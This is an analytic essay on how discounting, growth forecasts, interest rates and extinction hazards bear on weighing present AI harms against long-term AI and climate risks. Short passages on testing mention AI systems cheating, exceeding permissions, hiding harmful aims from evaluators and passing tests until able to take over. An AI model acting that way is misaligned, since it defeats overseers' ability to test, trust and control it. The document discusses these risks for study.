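Climate scientists can check their estimates against measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat and traces of earlier temperatures in ice and sediments. If the climate were extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide, past changes in the gas should have caused bigger temperature swings than those traces indicate. This evidence helped scientists narrow the range for climate sensitivity. It is much less useful for estimating the damage from a given amount of warming, although Nordhaus tried to use records of past economic collapses to put bounds on the risk of extreme damage.

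Nothing comparable limits estimates of AI risk, and people often use analogies. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, Yann LeCun reasoned that technological breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures, while Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Neither comparison gives a probability. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* suggests that the dangers of AI could arrive sooner than many effects of climate change. If so, there may also be less time to collect better evidence.

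Records of AI incidents could show how often AI systems cheat or exceed their permissions, and whether this happens less as models become more capable, which would test Thorstad's expectation directly. But a record without any catastrophes is weak evidence that the risk is low. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten years without an AI catastrophe rule out only an annual chance above about 26%. Ruling out an annual chance above 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without one. Both calculations assume that the risk stays constant, which is unlikely while companies keep releasing more capable systems.

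Tests of model behaviour can produce far more data, because researchers can run the same test thousands of times. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes plans to find better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control, and to measure how well automated monitors work. But even if a model never tries to get around its restrictions in 10,000 test runs, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model used a million times a day would make about 300 attempts a day.

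That calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as it does in the test. A system with harmful aims might have reason to hide them, and researchers may not be able to discover them by asking it to explain its choices. Only 20% of respondents to Grace's survey thought users in 2028 would likely be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices. A system could also pass every test because it is not yet capable of a takeover, which would be weak evidence about a more capable successor.

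## Whether AI-driven growth makes later losses count for less

At the growth rate Nordhaus assumed, people a century from now would be about seven times richer than people today. Some economists think AI could make incomes grow much faster. Growth discounting would then shrink later losses much more, including losses well before 2100.

When η is 2, raising growth from 2% to 10% a year increases the growth part of the discount rate from 4 percentage points to 20. The table adds Nordhaus's δ of 1.5% and gives the present value of $1 million of future damage. Its middle row uses a growth rate of 4.1%, which comes from *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026). The paper projects that rate for 2100 if AI changes the economy as much as an industrial revolution did.

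| Growth (g) | r | Value today, damage in 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.5% | $585,000 | $201,000 | $4,700 |
| 4.1% | 9.7% | $396,000 | $62,000 | $95 |
| 10% | 21.5% | $143,000 | $2,900 | less than a cent |

Even with Stern's ethical parameters, a δ of 0.1% and an η of 1, growth of 10% gives a discount rate of 10.1%, nearly twice Nordhaus's. For a foundation that accepts the figures in the bottom row, preventing $1 million of fraud this year does as much good as preventing $7 million in ten years.

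But nobody knows whether such growth will come. If annual growth of 2% and 10% are equally likely, $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about $2,350 today, half of what it would be worth if slow growth were certain. This is equivalent to using a single discount rate of about 6.2%. Tarsney reports a general version of this result from Eric Posner and David Weisbach, who find that over long periods the right discount rate approaches the one for the most pessimistic growth forecast. A possible AI boom therefore reduces the present value of distant losses much less than a certain one would.

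### Large losses and deaths

The Ramsey rule gives the value of one extra dollar, so it understates losses of a large share of people's income and cannot be used to value extinction. With η at 2, losing half of one's income does twice as much harm as the rule implies, and losing 90% does ten times as much.

Climate economists face a milder form of this problem. Ye and colleagues compared whole futures by asking what percentage of consumption people would give up every year to avoid the worse one. They did not use the social cost of carbon, because it measures the damage from one extra tonne. If AI brings very fast growth and climate policy stays weak, the extra warming is equivalent to permanently losing 23% of consumption.

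Deaths differ from lost income even when only a few people die. In an example of Tarsney's, someone consumes $50,000 a year for 100 years. Cutting that to $40,000 a year takes away a fifth of their lifetime consumption but only a tenth of their wellbeing, because an extra dollar adds less wellbeing the more they already consume. Dying at 80 instead of 100 takes away a fifth of both. Growth discounting therefore makes sense for lost income but not for lost years of life.

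Economists can still put a price on a later death, but the price has to rise as people get richer. The money value of a year of life is the wellbeing in that year divided by the wellbeing from an extra dollar. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts it at about six times what an average American consumes in a year. If η is 2 and death counts as zero, his formula for wellbeing is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

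where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. After ten years of 10% growth, c is about 2.6, and a year of life is worth about 44 times today's yearly consumption instead of six. Each dollar counts for only about 15% as much as it does now. Multiplying the two gives 6.6, slightly more than the present 6, so growth discounting has cancelled out completely and only δ is left.

The cancellation works only if the regulator raises the value of life enough. Even with δ at zero, a death in ten years would count for about 39% of a death today if the regulator raised that value only in proportion to income, and for only 15% if the regulator left it at $10 million.

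Tarsney makes a similar point about things money cannot replace. As people get richer, they will pay more for a tropical island holiday, but the supply of tropical islands hardly grows. Over the past century, rich countries went from spending almost nothing on protecting wilderness and species to billions of dollars a year, even though other entertainment became cheaper and more plentiful. Tarsney was writing about climate change, but some losses from AI look similar. Cheaper goods would not compensate a woman whose colleagues have seen faked sexual images of her, or people who can no longer vote out their government.

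### People who get poorer

A discount rate based on average growth also undervalues losses to people whom AI makes poorer. Suppose average consumption rises 2.6 times in ten years, but a translator who loses her job to AI has to live on 30% less than before. With η at 2, losing a further dollar would hurt her about twice as much as it would today. The discount rate would give that dollar 15% of the weight of a dollar lost today, which is nearly 14 times too low.

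The good that money does depends on how poor the recipient is, and the date may not matter at all. Tarsney imagines giving some money to one of two people, the first of whom would receive it in 50 years and the second in 100. Both will consume half as much as the giver, so with η at 1 the money would do either of them twice as much good as it would do the giver. This can be expressed as a discount rate of −1.4% a year for the earlier person and −0.7% for the later one, but the rates differ only because they must produce the same answer over different periods.

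Fast growth would make it easier to compensate the people who lose. A government could tax AI companies and pay the translator a pension. But the possibility of compensation answers the objection only if somebody makes the transfer, and the same is true of Nordhaus's argument for investing instead of building a sea wall.

### How much risk growth could justify

If AI brings both fast growth and a danger of extinction, people might accept some of the danger for the sake of the growth. Jones built *The A.I. Dilemma* around that choice, before his model of safety spending. In its simplest version, consumption grows by 10% for every year that people run an advanced AI, and each of those years also carries a probability h of ending humanity. They can stop whenever they like. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors keep their higher consumption forever. They should keep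 running the AI as long as

h × v(c) < g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is 6 today and rises as people get richer. Jones tried 1% and 2% for h, and described both numbers as "completely made up".

If h is 1%, people should stop running the AI when v reaches 10. With η at 1, v rises so slowly that they should run it for 40 years. By then, consumption would be 55 times as high, and the cumulative chance of extinction would be 33%. With η at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. With η at 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction. If h is 2%, they should never start, for any of these values of η. The discount rate cancels out of the calculation because the higher consumption and the loss of life would both last forever.

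A second version has a single risk of extinction, p, at the moment people adopt AI. It also allows for the 2% growth they would have without it. Jones calculated the highest p worth accepting, first for growth of 10% and then for a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite immediately:

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
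|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds so little when η is 2 because wellbeing, which is 6 today, can never go above 7. If people would otherwise stay at today's level forever, they should accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones's figure is half that because people would be getting richer anyway.

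Longer lives make a large difference because this ceiling does not apply to them. In the columns that include them, AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, so people are risking years of life to gain more years.

Caring more about the future can make these people more willing to take the risk. Jones lowered the discount rate in the infinite-consumption case, with η at 2. The acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI didn't lengthen lives, as a longtermist would expect. But if AI did lengthen lives, it rose from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This result comes from adding up years of life across everyone who will ever live. On that view, doubling the length of all later lives is worth a 50% chance that there will be no later lives, a trade many people would reject. Jones also notes that in his model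 a 10% chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and that many people are instinctively more cautious.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that the acceptable risk is extremely sensitive to risk aversion (η). It concludes that society spends too little on AI safety even with η at 1, the value most favourable to taking risks in Jones's results. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added 2% growth to the simplest version of Jones's model for the years when the AI is not running. In one case this cut the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, because people who will get richer anyway gain less from taking the risk.

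Jones's calculation leaves out safety research, and he points out that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. The calculation therefore doesn't show that anyone has to accept the risk now.

### The cost of delay

Delaying superintelligence harms people who will die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts 170,000 deaths a day from all causes, or about 62 million a year, and argues that superintelligence could prevent most of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

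Like Shulman and Thornley's calculation, Bostrom's counts only people alive today, but it often favours speed. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, and would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

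which holds for any p below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Few people would give up 40 years for a 3% chance of 1,400. Bostrom accepts that most people would refuse even a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and some of his later models give extra years less value in a life that is already long. The choice is also rarely between now and never. If safety research keeps lowering the risk, people have to decide how long to wait:

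| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay, δ = 0 | Best delay, δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | a tenth | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | a hundredth | none | 29 years |
| 50% | a tenth | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | half | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

The average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile if another year of research improves their chances by more than that. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and δ is zero, they should launch once the risk is down to about 19%.

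A higher δ usually favours delaying the launch of superintelligence, the opposite of its effect on climate policy. The benefit of launching is mostly extra centuries of life, which count for less at a higher δ, while the risk of dying from the launch is immediate. The effect reverses if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, because an impatient person then wants the better life to start soon.

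Old, sick and poor people have the most to gain and the least to lose from an early launch of advanced AI, so giving extra weight to the worst off usually shortens the best delay before launch. Someone who puts present harms first might see this as a reason for speed, but the case for speed depends on the new treatments reaching the poor.

Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations, and he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the analysis as mostly a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

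None of this is an argument against funding alignment research, which need not delay anything. At a starting risk of 50%, the best delay would fall from 9.4 years to 3.9 if research removed half the remaining risk each year instead of a tenth. Even people who want new medicines soon therefore have a reason to fund it.

### What interest rates show

If investors expected AI to bring very fast growth, real (after-inflation) interest rates might already reflect it. In 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the Ramsey rule in reverse to infer people's expectations from those rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect to be dead by then also have little reason to save. Expecting either a boom or extinction should therefore raise real rates. Rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low at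 the time, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

Robertson (2026) reported in August, in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, that real yields in major economies were at their highest in more than a decade. The real yield on 10-year US government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). With δ at 1%, a real rate of 3% implies expected growth of 2% a year if η is 1 and 1% if η is 2, neither of which looks like an AI boom.

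That doesn't mean investors have ruled one out. Suppose real rates would be 5.5% with growth of 2%, as in Nordhaus's figures, and there is a 10% chance that growth of 10% is about to start. The 30-year rate rises only to about 5.9%. Even if the chance is 50%, it rises only to 7.9%, because a bond's price depends mostly on the slow-growth future, in which its owner will need the money more. The 10-year rate is more sensitive and rises to 10.6% if the chance is 50%.

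A small change in rates could easily have another cause. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026) that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. The US government was also on course to borrow about $1.9 trillion in 2026. This borrowing can push up rates whatever people believe about growth in the 2030s.

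Market reactions to AI news don't settle the question. Brooks (2026) argues in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* that if data-centre construction had been driving up long-term yields, yields should have fallen in early November, when investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. They hardly moved, so Brooks blames government deficits. But three weeks earlier, the nominal 10-year yield had fallen by 0.09 percentage points in a day after what Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, called an AI scare.

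Economists also dispute whether expecting AI should raise interest rates at all. In Caleb Maresca's model, which allows for differences between people and is summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. This could happen if workers like the translator fear that AI will take their jobs. They may then want to put more money into safe bonds, however fast average income grows, which pushes bond yields down.

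*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion with a different argument. If people's wealth will determine how much AI labour they control, they compete to build up wealth beforehand, which pushes interest rates well above what growth alone would explain.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means more of today's goods, people might borrow to enjoy some of them early. But if it means treatments that stop ageing, which nobody can buy today, people have a reason to save.

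A real interest rate near 3% is weak evidence against a widely expected boom and little evidence either way about extinction. If rates did rise sharply, it would be hard to tell whether investors expected a boom or extinction. If rates were high because investors expected extinction, it would also make no sense to use those rates to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

### Whether the discount rate should fall to zero

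Ayoki (2025), in *Artificially created scarcity*, argues that AI should drive the discount rate to zero, not raise it. The paper reaches this result by subtracting a new term from the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg − Ω

Here Ω (omega) stands for the value of finishing very long projects sooner, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air or building defences against asteroids. Ayoki estimates that Ω will be as large as δ + ηg by 2040, which leaves a discount rate of 0.07%. If AI spreads more slowly, the rate settles at 1.1%.

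The result depends entirely on Ω, and the case for including it is weak. If AI cuts the time needed to build an asteroid defence from 30 years to 15, an economist can count that directly as a benefit of the project. It doesn't justify giving more weight to a dollar received in 2060 for something else. Ayoki proposes testing whether yields on 50-year inflation-linked bonds follow the model's rate down. Yields on shorter bonds have been rising, although 2040 is still a long way off.

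Ye and colleagues do not need a falling discount rate to show that AI could make climate damage more important. They added AI to DICE and kept the discount rate constant, to separate AI's effects from those of a changing rate. What stays constant in their formula is the weight on later wellbeing, which corresponds to δ, so an extra dollar still counts for less as people get richer. These are their estimates of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide under current climate policy:

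| | Growth per person | Damage per tonne in 2050 | Damage per tonne in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% by 2100 | $166 | $492 |
| AI like earlier computing | about 2.1% | $126 | $376 |
| AI like an industrial revolution | 4.1% by 2100 | $425 | $4,107 |

With modest growth, AI reduces climate damage by helping people adapt to warming. With very fast growth, the extra emissions outweigh that benefit. The best carbon tax is then lower in the near term than it would be without AI, but higher in 2100, at $557 a tonne compared with $356.

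Growth can raise the damage in spite of growth discounting because DICE treats climate damage as a share of output. A richer world has more to lose, so the damage grows along with the economy. For any loss that stays a fixed share of income, the discount rate to apply to its size today is therefore

δ + (η − 1)g

If fraud always takes the same share of people's income, its later victims lose more dollars as they grow richer. Growth then drops out of the calculation if η is 1, as it did for Nordhaus's wrinkle. If η is 2, growth of 10% adds 10 points to δ instead of 20. A foundation that applied the full 21.5% rate to today's dollar losses would therefore undervalue protecting later victims.

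## Whether the chance of extinction shrinks the value of the future

A benefit a century from now is worth less if there may be nobody left to enjoy it. Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1% a year solely to allow for extinction. If h is the hazard rate, the chance each year that humanity ends, the probability that somebody will be alive to receive a benefit t years from now is (1 − h)^t. That probability shrinks over time as a discounted value does, so an economist can use h as δ in the Ramsey rule.

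If the annual chance of extinction is a constant h, humanity can expect to last about 1/h more years, which is 1,000 years at 0.1% and 100 years at 1%. If Nordhaus's δ of 1.5% were the annual chance of extinction, humanity could expect to last about 67 more years and would have a 22% chance of surviving the next century.

Climate models treat the extinction risk, h, as a fixed input because a carbon tax has little effect on whether an asteroid or a nuclear war ends humanity. Mintz-Woo defends discounting for risks that a policy barely affects, but this defence does not cover alignment research, because the purpose of that research is to lower h.

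In the earlier invented case, a donor could either prevent 20,000 deaths from present AI harms or lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. The right choice can still depend on the hazard. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year has the same effect as a δ of 0.1%, cutting the value of the second option from about 100 million expected lives to about 108,000. With a hazard of 1%, the value falls to 18,000, and the donor should prevent the present deaths. Someone who gives every generation equal weight can therefore still put present harms first if they think extinction is likely enough.

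### Why a higher risk does not make prevention more valuable

This seems backwards, since people usually do more about a danger the more likely it is. Thorstad explains the puzzle in *High risk, low reward* with a model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, h.

If humanity survives this century, it gets v for this century, (1 − h)v in expectation for the next, (1 − h)²v for the one after, and so on. The sum is v/h. A policy that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × h. The policy is therefore worth

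f × h × v/h = f × v

and the level of risk has cancelled out. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, but the survivors can expect only five centuries, including this one. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by one point, and the survivors can expect 50. Either way, the gain is half a century.

An action that affects only this century's risk can be worth at most one century of human life. Thorstad notes that cutting the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth less in a riskier world. A point is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

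Thorstad tries several changes that might restore the enormous values longtermists expect. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of a present century when the risk is 20%, and 50 present centuries when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of that number, the figures are 4.5 and 49,950. Growth therefore raises the value of cutting risk far more for people who think extinction is unlikely than for pessimists. Without growth, even cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

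The result changes completely if only this century is dangerous. Surviving it is then worth v divided by the later, lower risk. With a 10% risk now and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains

f × 10% × v/0.1% = 100 × f × v

which is a hundred times as much as before. But the danger has to pass quickly. Thorstad calculated the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk stays at 20% per century for a while and then falls. The results are in present centuries:

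| Risk per century after the fall | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16.) He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. If the danger lasts only for the weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot to survive it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and the money is better spent on enjoying the time left.

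### Whether the danger will pass

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was living through a "time of perils", in which its technology had outgrown its wisdom. Toby Ord and many other longtermists agree, and expect the risk to fall if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad doubts this, because if new technology made this century dangerous, more powerful technology should make later centuries more dangerous, unless people become much better at managing it.

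Ord hopes that humanity will mature, becoming more patient and united. Thorstad replies that the effect of unity is limited, because a government that now acts for 5% of the world's people would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction if it acted for everyone, while the risk has to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks. A few colonists on Mars are also unlikely to stop a superintelligent system that had taken control of the Earth.

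AI may differ from these other dangers because humanity might have to survive it only once. Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, contrasts it with nuclear war, which could start in any year as long as the weapons exist. Superintelligent AI may be impossible, and if it is possible, people may survive its arrival. Either way, the danger need not return every century. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the related argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. That is a large omission for anyone deciding whether to fund alignment research.

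Getting past AI would not be enough by itself. Suppose AI carries a 10% extinction risk this century and none afterwards, while all other risks total 3% in every century. Removing a fraction f of the AI risk is then worth about three times f × v. For it to be worth close to a hundred times f × v, the other risks would also have to fall to about 0.1% per century. Rendall thinks a benign superintelligence might suppress them permanently. But for as long as it existed, it would have to stay benign and people would have to keep it out of the wrong hands.

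Still, longtermists don't need to show that the danger will probably pass. Rendall gives a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, but admits that this is a subjective judgement. Suppose the risk is 10% this century, with a 5% chance that it then falls to 0.1% per century and a 95% chance that it stays at 10%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth about six times f × v, and most of that value comes from the 5% chance that the risk falls. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* likewise argues that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if we are nearly certain that the risk will never fall to almost nothing.

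The same post argues that reducing extinction risk still beats short-term work even if Thorstad's arithmetic is right, and in the donor's case it does. Ord's one-in-six risk per century is about 0.18% a year. If that risk stayed constant forever, the donor's cut in extinction risk would be worth about 63,000 expected lives, which is far less than 100 million but about three times the 20,000 deaths from present harms.

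Critics can also ask why the donor counts people born later only when valuing the prevention of extinction. A person saved from bad medical advice may have children and grandchildren too. At a hazard of 0.1% a year and with a stable population, each person alive today can expect about 12.5 descendants before humanity ends. If the donor counts descendants for both options, preventing 20,000 deaths is worth about 270,000 lives, compared with 108,000 for the cut in extinction risk. The hazard then no longer affects which option is better, because it changes both totals in the same proportion.

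A longtermist can reply that saving one person may not increase the future population by that person's full number of descendants. If housing or land limits the population, some of those descendants will live in place of other people's descendants. Extinction is different because nobody would be left whose descendants could make up for the loss.

Rendall adds that a discount for extinction covers only outcomes in which nobody is left. Survivors of a nuclear war would still benefit from a cooler climate, and so would people who had permanently lost control to AI.

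### Averaging over an uncertain hazard

At Stern's 0.1% a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving another 10,000 years, although farming alone is already about 10,000 years old. Rendall finds this far too pessimistic. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure at least ten times too high, and Rendall suggests treating the two estimates as equally credible. The chance of survival is then the average of the chances at 0.1% and 0.01%:

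| Years from now | Survival at 0.1% | Survival at 0.01% | Average | Single yearly hazard with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 94.7% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.5% | 63.6% | 0.045% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 0.017% |

The single rate starts near the midpoint of the two estimates and falls towards the lower one. If Stern is right, humanity will almost certainly be gone in 10,000 years, so nearly all of the average chance of surviving that long comes from the possibility that Ng is right. The expected length of the future is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years. Averaging the two hazards first would give only about 1,800 years.

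The same mathematics supports declining discount rates in climate policy, such as the UK Treasury's. Weitzman showed that when future interest rates are uncertain, the right discount rate for the distant future approaches the lowest of the possible rates.

The rate declines only if the uncertainty is about a hazard that persists. If the hazard switched at random between 0.1% and 0.01% every year, the good and bad years would average out, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about 0.4% instead of 18.4%.

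This averaging does not refute Thorstad's formula either. If the hazard is constant, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century whatever the hazard's level, so uncertainty about the level does not change the value. Uncertainty does raise the value of a cut of fixed size, such as the donor's one in a million, and it raises the value of any cut if the hazard might fall later.

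### Growth and the willingness to pay for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the most detailed reason to expect the hazard to fall, which is that richer societies will spend more on safety. In their model, better technology raises both income and the hazard, and people can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. In the version they simulate, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, but giving up half of the consumption that technology makes possible cuts the hazard by three-quarters. A society whose technology doubles can therefore keep its consumption the same, put all the gain into safety, and face half the old hazard.

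Poor societies in the model adopt every risky technology, because extra consumption is worth so much to them. The hazard therefore rises at first, then falls as people grow richer and value extra consumption less and survival more. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in pollution. The hazard falls fast enough to make lasting survival possible only if η is above 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard at Stern's 0.1%, with growth of 2% and an η of 1.5. The hazard then rises for about another 25 years before falling, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never causing an existential catastrophe. If the hazard stayed at 0.1% forever, that chance would be zero. They chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast. But it shows that today's hazard is a poor guide to the length of the future. The planner in the simulation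 discounts later wellbeing at 2% a year and still eventually makes the world safe.

Faster growth shortens the dangerous period. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping growth would keep the hazard at its current level, which would make catastrophe certain eventually. A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

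Thorstad criticised an earlier draft for treating consumption as the source of danger, when pessimists are mostly worried about technology. In the 2024 model the hazard rises with technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner think answers this criticism. His other objection still applies. The result assumes that society chooses the best possible safety policy, but countries have reason to let others pay for safety. In 2019 comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier draft, Carl Shulman similarly argued that governments may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy, lasting long enough, would reverse their result.

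They also accept that the result may not hold if the danger lies in developing a technology rather than in having it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this distinction to AI. State hazard is the danger each month from the models already in use, and step hazard is the danger of each advance to a more capable one. Slowing development adds months of state hazard and does not by itself change the total step hazard, so it helps only if people use the extra time to make the later steps safer.

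Gan's scenario starts from the AI Futures Project's example of a 75% chance of catastrophe if a company develops AI at full speed. If the company instead puts all its computing power into safety research first, it can follow the same development path later using a smaller share of its growing computing power, and spend the rest on safety. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet Gan's limits on monthly risk and delay. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, but if the estimate is roughly right, the choice of policy would change the hazard by far more than the difference between Stern's and Ng's figures for it.

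### Why the fear of extinction might make people impatient

People's beliefs about h can also affect how much they are willing to do to reduce it. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), who also wrote *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who come to expect extinction will become more impatient and less willing to pay to prevent it.

In their model, everyone faces a yearly chance m of dying while humanity survives and a yearly chance h of dying in an extinction, and there is no other reason to discount the future. A selfish person discounts at about m + h, because the cause of their death makes no difference to them. Someone who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves, in a population of constant size, discounts only at h. If they die but humanity survives, their children can still enjoy what they saved. Extinction would kill the children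 too, however many they had.

Suppose m is 1% and h is 0.1%. The selfish person discounts at about 1.1% a year and the parent at 0.1%. If both come to believe that h is 1%, the selfish person's rate rises to 2%, which is less than double, while the parent's rises tenfold to 1%. For the parent, the present value of a benefit 50 years away falls from about 95% of its full value to about 61%.

Growiec and Prettner think this could help explain why governments spend so little on preventing climate change, pandemics and AI catastrophe. But they also say that governments act as if h were about zero, and people can't be impatient because of a danger they don't believe in, so the explanation doesn't fit present behaviour very well. The effect may also be small. According to a review of experiments that they cite, adults discount the future at about 33% a year on average, so an extra percentage point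 would be barely noticeable.

The model also leaves out any choice about how much to spend on prevention. This matters because, under Thorstad's formula, a measure that removes a tenth of this century's risk is worth the same whether that risk is 2% or 20%, so believing in a higher risk need not weaken the case for the measure. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception of this kind for people convinced that a particular measure will work. Their prediction is more plausible for projects that bring benefits slowly and do not reduce the risk of extinction, such as a railway or a pension fund.

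Even if the prediction is right, it does not justify what people will do. A family that thinks its house may burn down has good reason to put off buying a new kitchen, but not to put off repairing the wiring. Likewise, a government that believes h is 1% can give less weight to a railway's benefits in 2126 without spending less on lowering h. If warnings do make voters impatient, campaigners would do better to describe the danger together with a remedy that people believe in.

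## Whether present and long-term work compete, and what both sides can support

A foundation that gives $10 million to alignment research cannot give the same $10 million to victims of AI fraud. But people who complain that talk of extinction diverts attention usually mean that it reduces the total money, public concern and lawmakers' time that society devotes to present harms. That broader claim could be false even though every grant involves a choice, because a donor who funds alignment research might otherwise have given to a museum.

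The difference matters for the arithmetic. In the earlier example, $1 billion could either save 10,000 people from present harms or lower the chance of extinction, and with no delay the cut had to be larger than 1.25 in a million to save more lives. If only a tenth of the money would otherwise have gone to present harms, spending it on extinction gives up 1,000 lives, and a cut of 0.125 in a million is enough. (The true threshold is a little higher, since the other nine-tenths would have done some good too.)

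### The diversion claim and its tests

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in a November 2026 interview that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that existential risk is "stealing all the attention" (Mills, 2026, *Wharton's Mollick*). He wants governments to work out how to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and he fears that nobody will discuss this if the only question is whether AI will kill everyone. Nick Clegg made a similar complaint from within the industry in 2023, when he was a senior executive at Meta, warning that speculative predictions could crowd out nearer problems.

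The best test so far concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly from the US and some from the UK. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. In the first experiment, people rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

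The third experiment, with 4,800 people, asked for all three ratings. These are the changes in people's ratings after they read about existential risk:

| Rating | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
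| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The −0.42 is the only result that looks like diversion. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it disappeared in the larger experiment. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

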